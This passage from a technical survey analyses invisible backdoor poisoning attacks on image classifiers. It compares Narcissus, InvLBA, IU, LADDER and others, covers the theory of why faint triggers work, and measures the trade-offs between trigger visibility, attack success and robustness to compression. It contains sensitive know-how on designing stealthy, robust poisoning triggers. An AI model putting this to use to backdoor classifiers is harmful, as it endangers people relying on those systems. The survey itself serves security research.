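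They poisoned 5% of Imagenette, about half of the target class, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the result. The next table also shows how often the triggers worked on a model with no backdoor.

| Pixel limit ε (of 255) | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.5% | 36.1% |
| 15 | 41.6% | 85.5% |
| 20 | 42.9% | 89.3% |
| 25 | 45.7% | 95.5% |
| 30 | 41.4% | 99.0% |

The pixel limit matters a great deal here, unlike in Saha's test, because it restricts the trigger at test time as well as the training images. Much of the success also occurs without poisoning, because the generator learned to mislead the clean classifier directly. At a limit of 10, the backdoor added only about 13 points.

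The LPIPS term did little to make the changes smaller. With changes limited to 30 levels, the poisoned images had a PSNR of 19.5 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 27 levels, close to the maximum. The term may have made the pattern less conspicuous, but the LPIPS score was still 0.33. Luo and colleagues call the attack stealthy because their version of Turner's attack, with a visible square, scored worse, at 18.3 dB and 0.45, but that comparison does not show that people would fail to notice the changes.

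### Faint in training, strong in use

Several of these attacks use a much stronger trigger at test time than in the poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues argue that test images get less review, because a running system often has to classify its inputs at once, while a curator can examine training images at leisure. Saha and colleagues likewise consider it more important for the trigger to be easy to apply at test time than hard to see.

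Turner and colleagues trained models with a faint corner pattern that changed pixels by only 16 levels, then tested them with the same pattern at full strength. When the faint pattern had worked more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one worked almost every time.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect with a trigger that needs no surrogate model or optimisation. It raises and lowers alternate pixels by the same fixed amount, in a checkerboard pattern. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so this pattern is unusual in natural images and easy for a model to detect. Strengths in the table are in pixel levels out of 255.

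| Dataset | Poisoned images | Strength in training | ASR at that strength | Strength at test | ASR at test strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 10 | 74.4% | 15 | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 4 | 37.5% | 10 | 95.9% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 520 | 12 | 50.3% | 24 | 89.2% |

A paper can therefore show training images with nearly invisible changes while reporting a success rate achieved with a far more visible trigger. The main Narcissus results limit pixel changes to 16/255 in training and 48/255 at test time, which guarantees a PSNR of at least 24.0 dB and 14.5 dB respectively. Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks conceals the patch completely in training but shows it openly at test time. Claims of invisibility should therefore specify whether they cover training images, test images, or both, and success rates should be reported with the visibility of the triggered images that produced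 them.

### InvLBA: limiting the change inside an image generator

Developers with few training images sometimes use an image generator to produce variations of them, a practice called generative data augmentation. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, found that existing clean-label attacks usually get weaker when the attacker adds their triggers to generated images. Averaged over six small datasets, Narcissus's ASR fell from 25.3% to 18.4%. For COMBAT, which trains a trigger generator together with a surrogate, it fell from 22.7% to 7.9%.

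Their own attack, InvLBA, inserts the trigger while the generator is still making the picture. It uses Stable Diffusion, which works on a latent, a compressed grid of numbers that represents the image. The generator encodes an original photograph as a latent, adds noise, removes the noise in steps and decodes the result into pixels. Partway through, InvLBA changes the latent z to

z′ = (1 + w)·z + u,

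where w and u are the same for every poisoned image. It then clips z′ so that no value differs from z by more than ρ, and the generator finishes the picture as usual. To find w and u, Xiang and colleagues adjust them until a surrogate classifier gives the decoded images the target label. They use a one-step estimate of the finished picture for this, because they cannot trace the effect of w and u back through all the steps.

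The limit ρ applies to the latent, so it does not bound the change in any pixel. A small shift in the latent can alter a contour or a texture, and the remaining steps tend to blend the change into the scene. The residual differs from picture to picture even though w and u are fixed. The usual similarity scores are also harder to interpret, because a clean generated image already differs from the photograph it came from. A low PSNR against that photograph would therefore not indicate a trigger. Xiang and colleagues rely on a test with people for evidence that the trigger is invisible.

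The experiments generated four images from each original and poisoned 20% of the target class. The table compares InvLBA with the best result of any other attack tested, with or without augmentation.

| Dataset | InvLBA ASR | Best other ASR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 images per class | 98.3% | 12.5% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 72.4% | 40.9% |
| CelebA | 97.6% | 75.2% |
| Caltech-101 | 53.2% | 19.5% |
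| Cars | 39.9% | 21.4% |
| Pets | 69.1% | 32.4% |

InvLBA's average ASR was 71.7%, 46 points above the next best attack, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. When the victim's network had a different design from the surrogate's, the ASR ranged from 50% to 98%. Xiang and colleagues tuned the other attacks to be invisible, for example by limiting Narcissus's pixel changes to 8/255. But a limit on pixel changes can't be directly compared with InvLBA's limit on latent changes, so some of InvLBA's advantage may come from changing the images more visibly.

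Xiang and colleagues explain the advantage by how confident a clean model remains in the correct class after the attacker adds the trigger. When confidence is high, the picture's real content is still enough to classify it, so a model trained on it is less likely to learn the trigger. For pixel triggers on the ImageNet images, this confidence was 0.33 on original photographs and 0.45 on generated ones, and InvLBA lowered it to 0.38.

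The explanation fits these generated images but not all the results. InvLBA's 0.38 is still higher than the 0.33 for pixel triggers on original photographs, yet InvLBA was much more successful. On Pets, augmentation raised the confidence only from 0.29 to 0.30, while COMBAT's ASR fell from 18.1% to 4.4%. Narcissus is also hard to explain this way, because it deliberately raises a model's confidence in the target class and has still succeeded with very few poisoned images.

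## Why can a trigger too faint to see work at all?

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, and a pattern too faint to see can still be easy to detect in those numbers. Suppose someone lays a chessboard over a photograph, adds up the values on the black squares and subtracts the values on the white ones. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the two sums nearly cancel for most photographs. If an attacker raises every value on the black squares by two levels out of 255 and lowers every value on the white squares by two, few people would notice. But on a 32 × 32 colour image, the difference between the sums shifts by 6,144 levels, because all 3,072 small changes add up. Yang and colleagues used a checkerboard trigger of this kind, which worked with a single poisoned CIFAR-10 image.

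Each weighted sum of the pixel values corresponds to a direction in the space of images. Clean images vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others, such as the chessboard pattern. Two statistical theories relate a trigger's success to how much clean images vary in its direction.

### Triggers and the spread of clean images

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study a trigger η that adds the same residual to every image. With two classes and n training images, the attacker adds η to a share ρ of the images and gives them the target label. They define a model's risk as the average gap between the probability it gives a class and the correct probability. The attack counts as successful if, as n grows, the poisoned model's risk on both clean and triggered images falls as fast as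 the risk of a model trained on clean data.

For common ways of measuring the error, such as squared error, their upper bounds are

risk on triggered images ≤ (1/ρ) · [ r + K·q(‖η‖/4) ]

risk on clean images ≤ (1/(1 − ρ)) · [ r + K·q(‖η‖/4) ],

where ‖η‖ is the trigger's ℓ2 norm, K is a constant and r is the ordinary error of learning from the poisoned dataset. The function q(s) gives the share of clean images that lie at least s from their class average in the trigger's direction. The bounds apply once the trigger is large enough compared with the difference between the two class averages in that direction.

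Raising the poisoning rate lowers the risk for triggered images and raises it for clean ones. At a rate of 1%, the factor in front is 100 for triggered images and 1.01 for clean ones, while at 50% it is 2 for both. More data reduces r but not q, which measures how far the clean and triggered images overlap. The attacker can reduce q with a larger trigger, or with one in a direction where clean images vary little.

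If each image is drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper, the clean images of a class form a cloud, and the trigger moves some of the dots by a fixed distance. If that distance is small compared with the cloud's width, moved and unmoved dots mix, and because they have different labels, the model must misclassify some of them. But if the cloud is wide and very flat, a short move upwards takes the dots clear of it, while an equally short move sideways leaves them inside.

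Wang and colleagues work out the required size for Gaussian data, where the cloud is dense in the middle and thins out in every direction without ever quite ending. If the variance in the trigger's direction is σ², the overlap falls roughly like exp(−‖η‖²/32σ²). Suppose the clean model's risk falls like n^(−γ), where γ says how quickly the model improves with more data. The overlap keeps pace if

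‖η‖² ≥ 32σ²γ · ln n,

and the attack fails if the squared norm stays below some smaller multiple of ln n. The logarithm grows slowly. Going from a thousand training images to a million doubles ln n, so the trigger's norm has to grow by only 41%.

This growth comes from the definition of success. With a fixed trigger, the attack does not get worse as the dataset grows, but its risk levels off at a value set by the overlap while the clean model's risk keeps falling. An attacker content with a 95% success rate could use the same trigger for a dataset of any size.

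The required norm is proportional to σ, so the best direction is the one in which clean images vary least. If they do not vary at all in some direction, the overlap is zero for any shift, and Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger of any size then succeeds. On the sheet of paper, all the clean dots would lie on a single horizontal line. Moving a dot up even slightly takes it off the line, and a model that can draw a fine enough boundary can separate it from every clean dot. The corner pixels of MNIST digits come close to this case because they are black in nearly every image.

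To test the theory, Wang and colleagues drew 100 training points from two Gaussian clouds in the plane, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with variance 3 horizontally and 1/2 vertically. They poisoned 20% of the points with triggers of norm 1, 3 or 5 at five different angles. Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered points. The error on triggered points depended strongly on the angle and was lowest for vertical triggers. This fits the theory, because a trigger of norm 3 is 4.2 standard deviations long vertically but only 1.7 horizontally. But the experiment cannot separate this explanation from a second one based on where the classes lie. A horizontal trigger pushes points of one class towards the other, whereas a vertical trigger moves them at right angles to the line between the class centres.

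Wang and colleagues also take their comparison of four attacks on CIFAR-10 as support for the theory, but it is only suggestive. WaNet and two attacks designed to resist detection changed images more in low-variance dimensions than BadNets did, relative to the normal spread in those dimensions. But BadNets often has a success rate near 100% on CIFAR-10, so a large trigger doesn't need to rely on low-variance dimensions.

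### What rounding and limited training change

The claim that any shift suffices assumes that pixel values can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Stored images round these values to whole levels, so the smallest possible change is one level in one colour value. That change is still far too faint to see, with a PSNR of 83 dB on a 32 × 32 image.

Rounding also adds variation in directions that had none. It moves each pixel value by up to half a level, with a standard deviation of about 0.29 levels. If these errors are independent, clean images vary by at least that much in every direction that combines many pixels. Directions with no variation remain mainly where pixels never change, as in the corners of MNIST images.

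The result for Gaussian data with a very small σ is therefore more relevant to photographs. A trigger that changes all 3,072 values by one level has an ℓ2 norm of about 55 levels, or 190 times the standard deviation of rounding error. Camera noise and fine texture add more variation, but even with a standard deviation of five levels, the trigger would be 11 standard deviations long. The small changes add up in the trigger's direction, while independent noise partly cancels. This is probably the best general explanation of why a faint trigger can work, and it holds even if the data vary in every direction.

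Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that the theorem holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity. Its definition of success also allows the poisoned model's risk to exceed the clean model's by a constant factor, which may be very large. At a poisoning rate of 1%, for example, the risk bound for triggered images contains a factor of 100.

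Wang and colleagues' own test on MNIST illustrates the gap. They put a square patch in the lower right corner and varied its brightness. At a brightness of 3 out of 255, the backdoored model gave 91% of triggered digits the target label, but its accuracy on clean digits was only 89%. At 30, both figures were 99%. They present this as evidence that larger triggers work better. But the corner is almost always black, so according to the theorem, the fainter patch should eventually do just as well, which it did not do with a real dataset and finite training.

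Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate how long a network needs to learn a trigger. They use a simplified two-layer network and images made of separate patches. One patch contains a feature of the image's class, and the trigger replaces a patch of background. The trigger's direction is at right angles to every class feature and the calculation leaves out noise, so clean images do not vary in that direction at all. The training time is proportional to

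n / (m · σ₀ · ‖v‖³),

where m is the number of poisoned images, σ₀ the scale of the network's random starting weights and ‖v‖ the trigger's norm. Halving the number of poisoned images doubles the time, and halving the trigger's norm multiplies it by eight.

A similar formula gives the time to learn the class features. Suppose there are ten such features, as strong as the trigger, and the attacker poisons 1% of the images. The network then takes about ten times as long to learn the trigger as to learn the features, and about 80 times as long if the trigger is half as strong. A user who stops training once accuracy on clean images is good enough might stop before the backdoor forms. The third power comes from the activation function that Li and Liu chose, so in other networks the learning time may grow at a different rate as the trigger gets fainter. But in their model, any fixed amount of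 training would leave a faint enough trigger unlearned.

Many training methods also penalise large weights in the model, which sets another lower limit on trigger strength. A model needs a large weight to respond strongly to a faint trigger, and the penalty can make the total training loss lower when the model gets the poisoned examples wrong. Peinemann and colleagues analyse a linear classifier that adds up weighted input values. They prove that it learns a single poisoned example in a direction where clean data have no component if the example's norm exceeds 1/√w, where w is the weight of training errors relative to the penalty. At w = 1, this norm corresponds to a change of about 4.6 levels per value on a CIFAR-10 image, or a PSNR of 34.9 dB. For 100 identical poisoned examples, the same calculation gives a threshold a tenth as large, or about half a level, which is roughly the point at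 which rounding would erase the trigger anyway.

They also prove that a linear classifier poisoned in a direction that clean data doesn't use gives exactly the same answers on clean data as an unpoisoned one, because the weight it puts on that direction has no effect there. This helps explain how a backdoor can leave benign accuracy intact. However, their poisoned example consists of the trigger alone, whereas a poisoned photograph also has ordinary content with a wrong label, which can affect the model's answers on clean images.

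### How a training trigger can be too strong

Wang and colleagues' theory uses the same trigger in training and in use. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the trigger used after training and varies its strength during training. In practice, the attacker can choose the training strength more freely than the later trigger, which may be limited by something like the acceptable size of a sticker on a stop sign.

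They consider two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier that adds up weighted pixel values and chooses a class by the sign of the total score. The attacker takes a share ρ of the training set, all from one class, adds αv to each image and switches its label. Here v is a pattern of norm 1, and α sets its strength. The quantity of interest is h(α), the amount by which one unit of the trigger raises the score after training. For squared-error training on very large datasets, with as many pixel values as images or a fixed fraction of that number,

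h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²).

The constants are

A = τρg_v · [1 + 2τ(1 − ρ)g_μ]

B = 1 + τg_μ

C = τρg_v · [1 + τ(1 − ρ)g_μ].

The number τ depends on the penalty on large weights, the spread of the data and the number of pixel values per training image, but not on α. The term g_μ is larger when the two classes are easier to tell apart, and g_v is larger when clean images vary less in the trigger's direction. The formula assumes that the trigger is nearly orthogonal to the difference between the classes, which is true of most patterns when images have thousands of pixel values.

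For small α, the Cα² term hardly matters and h grows in proportion to α. The poisoned images look much like ordinary images of their original class, so the classifier has little to learn from. For large α, h shrinks in proportion to 1/α. The trigger is then so strong in the poisoned images that a small weight is enough to give them the target label, so training doesn't make the weight larger. When the attacker later applies a weaker trigger, that small weight barely changes the score.

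The peak lies where the slope of h is zero. The slope is

A(B − Cα²) / (B + Cα²)²,

so h peaks at α² = B/C. To get a sense of the numbers, set τ, g_μ and g_v to 1. At a poisoning rate of 5%, B is 2 and C is 0.0975, which puts the peak at α ≈ 4.5. At 20%, C is 0.36 and the peak moves down to α ≈ 2.4. With more poisoned images, the classifier learns the trigger at a lower strength, so the point at which extra strength becomes counterproductive comes sooner.

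Flynn and colleagues also show that accuracy on clean images rises with the strength of the training trigger. Images poisoned with a faint trigger resemble clean images with the opposite label, so fitting them distorts the boundary between the classes, while images with a strong trigger are easy to separate. This gain in accuracy appears only because real training sets are finite. In a simpler analysis with unlimited data, it disappears along with the random errors in the learned weights.

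They tested this on the airplanes and automobiles of CIFAR-10, with ρ = 0.05 and a 2 × 2 patch in the top left corner, and averaged the results over 25 runs. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the patch had a norm between 0 and 1.5 in training and 0.5 in use. With logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, clean accuracy rose as the training patch got stronger, while attack success peaked and then fell. Artificial Gaussian data with the same averages and spread gave similar curves. ResNet-18 showed the same pattern, although the mathematics does not cover such networks.

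In a further test with ResNet-18, Flynn and colleagues varied the trigger's direction. They took 20 patterns, ranging from the directions in which the photographs vary most to those in which they vary least, and tested each as a trigger with norm 0.5 in both training and use. The attack was most effective in the low-variance directions. Every trigger of this norm has a PSNR of 40.9 dB on a CIFAR-10 image, so PSNR could not have distinguished the effective triggers from the ineffective ones. The corner patch has the same PSNR at that norm, but it changes only 12 values, each by 37 levels, which makes it much easier to see.

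### How the two theories fit together

Wang and colleagues find that larger triggers help, while Flynn and colleagues find that a training trigger can be too large. The two results answer different questions. In the linear model, the attack success rate is

ASR = Φ( (α_test · h(α) − b) / s ),

where α_test is the strength of the trigger in use, b the score from the image's real content in favour of the correct class, and s the spread of scores. The function Φ converts the result into a probability. With α_test fixed, success depends on h(α), which rises and then falls. The score b also increases with α, which adds to the decline. If the attacker uses the same strength in training and in use, the trigger raises the score by α·h(α). This equals Aα²/(B + Cα²), which keeps rising towards A/C.

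The next table gives both quantities with τ, g_μ and g_v again set to 1.

| Training strength α | h(α), 5% poisoned | h(α), 20% poisoned | α·h(α), 5% poisoned | α·h(α), 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 1.42 |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, raising the training strength from 5 to 20 cuts the classifier's response to a fixed trigger by more than half. But if the trigger grows along with the training strength, its effect still rises by about 70%.

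The same formula accounts for the clean-label attacks that use a faint trigger in training and a strong one at test time. Once the model is trained, h(α) is fixed, so doubling α_test doubles the trigger's effect on the score. Flynn and colleagues' model uses wrong labels, but the reasoning about a trained linear classifier doesn't depend on how the poisoned images were labeled.

Both theories favour the directions in which clean images vary least, for somewhat different reasons. In Wang and colleagues' account, a trigger in such a direction separates poisoned images from clean ones. In the linear model, low variance increases g_v, because a large weight in that direction adds little noise to the scores of clean images. For any fixed α, a larger g_v means a larger h(α).

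The two analyses differ when the variance reaches zero. In Flynn and colleagues' model, the penalty on large weights keeps g_v finite, so a very faint trigger has very little effect even then. If the trigger is equally strong in training and in use, halving its strength in both cuts its effect to about a quarter. Wang and colleagues get a more favourable result for the attacker because they assume a model that, given enough data, can fit any boundary.

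### Why a visual constraint leaves these directions open

Visual-similarity constraints compare an altered image only with its own original, so they don't measure whether the change is unusual among clean images. Brightening a whole photograph by two levels gives a PSNR of 42.1 dB, and so does adding a chessboard pattern of plus and minus two levels. Photographs vary in overall brightness by tens of levels, so the brightening is lost in normal variation, but few clean photographs contain the chessboard pattern. A limit on MSE or PSNR restricts how far the attacker can move an image, but allows the same distance in every direction.

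An ℓ∞ limit favours faint patterns that cover the whole image. The ℓ2 norm of such a pattern grows with the square root of the number of values in the image. At a limit of 8/255, it can reach 1.7 on a 32 × 32 image and 12.2 on a 224 × 224 one. The same visual limit therefore allows a trigger with a much larger ℓ2 norm on larger images, although the images themselves may also vary more.

Human vision gives only partial protection against faint triggers. The directions in which photographs vary least are mostly fine alternations between neighbouring pixels, which people notice mainly in plain areas. A constraint based on SSIM can therefore push the trigger into the textured parts of the image. If those parts cover half the pixels, the trigger's norm falls by only 29%. But the texture adds its own variation, so the trigger's effect may fall by more than 29%.

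A trigger that avoids plain areas also differs from image to image. Neither theory covers this case, because both assume that every image gets the same residual. Wang and colleagues nevertheless say that their zero-variance result explains why ISSBA works, even though ISSBA computes a separate residual for each image. The result could still apply if the residuals all shifted the network's internal features in roughly the same direction, because the inputs in their theory can be features instead of pixels. ISSBA's residuals seem to have something in common, especially for faces, but its clean images would also have to vary little in that direction.

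## What does invisibility cost in attack success and robustness?

Making a trigger fainter usually lowers an attack's success rate, but by widely varying amounts. In one set of experiments, the same reduction in visible change lowered the success rate of one version of an attack by 11 percentage points and that of another version to nearly zero. A faint trigger can also work well on the attacker's own files but fail once someone compresses, blurs or resizes them.

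### Success at different PSNR limits

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, measured the trade-off on ImageNet. Their attack is universal, meaning that it has a separate trigger for each of the 1,000 classes, so the attacker can make the model give any image any label. One network produces all the triggers together. It treats the classes as points in a graph, links similar classes, and lets linked classes influence each other's triggers. For each triggered image, training minimises

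(1 − β) · max(0, p − PSNR) + β · L,

where L is the loss of a ready-made classifier on the target label and p is the PSNR limit. The penalty stops at p, like the one in Color Backdoor. All images with the same target label get the same residual, so their PSNRs are nearly equal.

The table shows results with eight poisoned images per class, or 0.62% of the training set. The second column expresses each limit as a typical change per pixel value.

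| PSNR limit | Typical change (of 255) | ASR, similar classes linked | ASR, no links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 dB | 12.8 | 93.1% | 83.9% |
| 28 dB | 10.2 | 92.0% | 62.6% |
| 30 dB | 8.1 | 91.3% | 15.1% |
| 32 dB | 6.4 | 83.4% | 1.7% |
| 34 dB | 5.1 | 82.0% | 1.1% |

With links, cutting the typical change by 60% lowered attack success by 11 points. The differences between the first three rows may be due to chance, because other tests in the paper give 92.7% and 93.8% for what seems to be the same setting as the third row. Without links, the attack collapsed. Lin and colleagues explain that linked triggers push the model's internal features in similar directions, so poisoned images for one class also help the model learn the triggers of related classes. Without this help, the model has only eight examples of each trigger, which may be enough to learn a strong trigger but not a faint one. Using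 too many links also weakened the attack. When Lin and colleagues linked less similar classes as well, the ASR fell from 82.9% at 26 dB to 72.0% at 34 dB.

They also compared IU with Univ, an earlier universal attack that overlays a Blend-style pattern. Univ's poisoned images have a PSNR of 19.3 dB, meaning that pixel values typically change by about 28 levels out of 255.

| Poisoned images per class | Poisoning rate | Univ ASR | IU ASR |
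|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.39% | 74.9% | 85.8% |
| 8 | 0.62% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| 11 | 0.86% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

The paper's abstract reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 91.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.16%, but that ASR corresponds to the 0.62% rate. Even so, the less visible attack did far better than Univ when few images were poisoned, so Univ's greater visibility did not make up for its weaker design.

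IU was fainter than Univ by all three scores only at limits of 30 dB or more, where its ASR ranged from 91.3% to 82.0%. At the 28 dB limit, its SSIM of 0.785 and LPIPS of 0.319 were both worse than Univ's 0.824 and 0.297.

The attack was much weaker on CIFAR-10. Poisoning 0.16% of the images, again eight per class, gave an ASR of only 23.3%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of classes, which leaves few related triggers to reinforce each other. Image size may matter too, since the same PSNR allows a perturbation with a much larger ℓ2 norm on ImageNet's larger images.

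### Adding an LPIPS term

A before-and-after comparison comes from federated transfer learning, where a server trains a network on public data and several participants then jointly retrain only its last layers on their private images. The early layers stay frozen, so the network can't learn to detect a new kind of pattern. In *Let's Focus*, Arazzi and Nocera (2024) therefore cover the part of an image that most influences the classification with a trigger made from features of the target class. This trigger is conspicuous, so they tried to make it less visible by adding LPIPS to its training loss.

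| Dataset | ASR without LPIPS term | LPIPS | ASR with LPIPS term | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 0.135 | 84.4% | 0.031 |
| CINIC-10 | 73.3% | 0.062 | 70.0% | 0.009 |
| SVHN | 72.1% | 0.290 | 70.0% | 0.104 |
| GTSRB | 86.5% | 0.135 | 81.1% | 0.038 |

The term reduced LPIPS by 64–86% and the ASR by two to seven points. In a third version, training also started from the image's original pixels instead of random noise. LPIPS fell slightly further, and the ASR dropped by another two or three points on three datasets. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the ASR rose to 76.7%, higher than without any visual constraint. These photographs often show neighbouring digits, and Arazzi and Nocera suggest that a pattern too unlike the rest of the picture makes the model rely more on those digits.

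The trigger was still visible. On CIFAR-10, its LPIPS with the added term was about 20 times that of a small square patch (0.0015), because the trigger covers the main subject of the picture. The experiment measures what is lost when a conspicuous trigger is made less conspicuous, and more may be lost in the last steps towards invisibility.

### Weakening a trigger step by step

To find the point at which existing triggers become too weak, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *A4O*, divided the strength of WaNet, Blend and an image-sharpening attack by larger and larger numbers until the ASR fell below 90%. The ASR of all three attacks fell as they got weaker, and it dropped severely at the lowest strengths.

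The account of this test is unclear about whether a new model is trained for each trigger strength. The text describes a model trained on the full-strength trigger, but the formula implies a new model for each strength. The distinction matters because a model trained on a strong trigger may respond weakly to a faint one even if a model trained on the faint trigger would respond well, as the linear theory of trigger strength predicts.

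Vu and colleagues then combined three weakened triggers in one image. The overlay was random noise at 0.5% opacity, which changes each pixel value by at most about 1.3 levels.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 ASR | CelebA ASR | TinyImageNet ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak warp | 90.7% | 93.5% | 99.96% |
| Faint noise overlay | 10.6% | 99.6% | 10.9% |
| Slight sharpening | 93.8% | 99.0% | 99.94% |
| All three together | 99.96% | 99.8% | 100% |

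On CIFAR-10, the noise overlay alone did no better than always guessing the same one of the ten classes. The combined trigger did clearly better than any single trigger on that dataset, but on the other two datasets at least one weakened trigger already worked almost every time. A combined trigger also changes the image more than any of its parts does alone. Vu and colleagues argue that people notice one large, consistent abnormality more easily than several small, different ones. They support this with example images, so it remains unclear how much more visible the trigger became in exchange for the extra success on CIFAR-10.

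### Trade-offs between several goals

To see how reliably a weighted loss balances success and faintness, Liu, Qiao and colleagues, in *LADDER*, minimised

α · L + (1 − α) · ‖t‖₂

on CIFAR-10, where L is the classification loss on clean and poisoned images and ‖t‖₂ the size of the trigger. They repeated the search ten times for each α. As α rose from 0.425 to 0.475, the results switched from faint triggers that mostly failed to strong triggers that mostly worked. Outside that range, changing α made little difference. At 0.45, repeated searches gave very different triggers, so an attacker could not count on getting a good compromise.

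The Pareto front is the set of triggers that no other trigger dominates, and it describes the available compromises without weighting the goals. One trigger dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose trigger A fails on 5% of images and has a norm of 1, while trigger B fails on 8% and has a norm of 2. A dominates B, so an attacker who cares only about these two goals has no reason to use B. If trigger C fails on 10% but has a norm of 0.5, neither A nor C dominates the other.

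Along the front, an attacker can make a trigger fainter only by giving up something else. An attacker who is not on the front can make the trigger fainter without giving up anything else, because a trigger exists that is at least as good in every respect. This may explain why published trade-offs differ so much. Stricter limits weakened IU much less when its classes were linked than when they were not, so the unlinked version was clearly not the best attack available at those limits.

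A weighted sum can miss part of the Pareto front. Suppose three triggers have failure and visibility scores of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6), where lower is better. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but no choice of weights would select the third. If the weights sum to 1, its total is always 6, while the better of the other two never totals more than 5.

LADDER instead uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for many compromises at once between low classification loss, a small ℓ2 norm and robustness to image processing. It starts with a group of triggers, combines and alters them at random, and tests the new ones on a surrogate model. It then drops any trigger if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, and fills any remaining places with the triggers closest to the values the attacker prefers. For robustness, the search favours changes to broad areas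 of light and dark over changes to fine detail.

Liu and colleagues also ran the search on CIFAR-10 with some goals left out. The last column gives the attack success rate after operations such as blurring and compression.

| Goals in the search | ASR | ℓ2 norm | ASR after image processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 99.88% | 2.94 | 11.4% |
| Success and faintness | 99.99% | 0.40 | 24.9% |
| Success and robustness | 99.85% | 3.51 | 93.8% |
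| Faintness and robustness | 94.83% | 0.20 | 64.6% |
| All three | 99.99% | 0.32 | 82.5% |

The trigger from the full search dominates those in the first two rows. The other two triggers remain on the Pareto front because one is the most robust and the other is the faintest. Adding faintness as a third search objective, alongside attack success and robustness, reduced the trigger's norm by 91%, which raises PSNR from about 24 to 45 dB. Robustness fell by 11 points, while attack success on unprocessed images did not fall.

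The search did not always find the best triggers. When it optimized only for success and faintness, it produced a trigger with a larger norm than when it optimized for all three goals, although the better trigger was available in both cases. This may be due to the algorithm's random steps or to the preferred norm, which Liu and colleagues had set at 0.4.

### Why compression, blur and resizing remove faint changes

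JPEG compression divides an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and represents each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform shade to a fine chequered pattern. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are generally larger for finer patterns because people notice them less. If a pattern's strength is less than half a step, rounding erases it.

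In a plain block, JPEG compression at quality 75 removes the chessboard pattern of plus and minus two levels but exactly preserves the uniform brightening by two levels, although both have the same PSNR. The chessboard has a strength of about 13 in the finest wave pattern, and the brightening has a strength of 16 in the uniform one. With its standard brightness table, JPEG rounds the first to a multiple of 50, which gives zero, and the second to a multiple of 8, which leaves it at 16. At quality 90, the chessboard's step shrinks to 20, and the chessboard survives because its strength is more than half a step.

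Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of itself and its neighbours. A common 3 × 3 blur weights neighbouring pixels 1:2:1 in each direction. It cancels the chessboard but preserves 99% of the height of a smooth wave 32 pixels long. Shrinking an image to half its width and height by averaging each 2 × 2 square also cancels the chessboard. Enlarging an image usually fills in the new pixels by averaging nearby ones, which softens fine patterns.

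A faint trigger is easiest for a model to learn when it alternates from pixel to pixel, but compression and blurring remove such fine patterns first. A trigger made of broad light and dark areas survives better but can be harder to learn.

Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by processing triggered images before giving them to the trained model. They compared several attacks, including FTrojan, which adds fixed changes at chosen middle and high frequencies, and a version of Narcissus with wrong labels. The last row shows a version of LADDER that searches only high frequencies.

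| Attack | PSNR | ASR, unprocessed | 3 × 3 blur | JPEG, quality 90 | JPEG, quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 36.7 dB | 98.8% | 15.1% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Narcissus | 18.6 dB | 99.99% | 4.4% | 89.3% | 70.1% |
| DUBA | 29.4 dB | 99.99% | 6.3% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| FTrojan | 41.2 dB | 99.8% | 6.5% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| LADDER | 44.8 dB | 99.95% | 95.2% | 89.9% | 79.8% |
| LADDER, high frequencies | – | 99.99% | 5.9% | 9.2% | 8.4% |

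LADDER had the highest PSNR of these attacks and the best overall resistance to blur and compression. Narcissus had the lowest PSNR and failed after a slight blur. Low visibility therefore did not make these triggers fragile. The two versions of LADDER are the clearest evidence that frequency affects robustness, because they differ only in the frequencies they use. The BadNets patch is plainly visible but also failed after blurring, probably because it is so small that it consists mostly of sharp edges.

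Frequency doesn't explain every result. Brightening the image by 10% lowered the ASR of the high-frequency version to 10.7%, although brightening does not remove fine detail. Liu and colleagues also report inconsistent average ASRs after processing for LADDER's main version, with 90.2% in this test and 82.5% in the comparison of search goals.

Blurring, used as a defence, lowered the LADDER model's accuracy on clean images from 92.8% to 66.4%. JPEG compression at quality 90 lowered it by only about one point. The same compression lowered the FTrojan model's clean accuracy by about three points and stopped the FTrojan attack almost completely.

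### When compression comes before training

In these tests, the models had learned their triggers from unprocessed images. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) instead assumed that a dataset is compressed before training, so they compressed both clean and poisoned images. This makes the test harder because the model never receives the original trigger, but easier because the model can learn whatever part of the trigger survives.

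The main experiments used a neural-network compressor and a ResNet18 classifier. "Adapted" means the attacker also controlled the compression and used it to protect the trigger.

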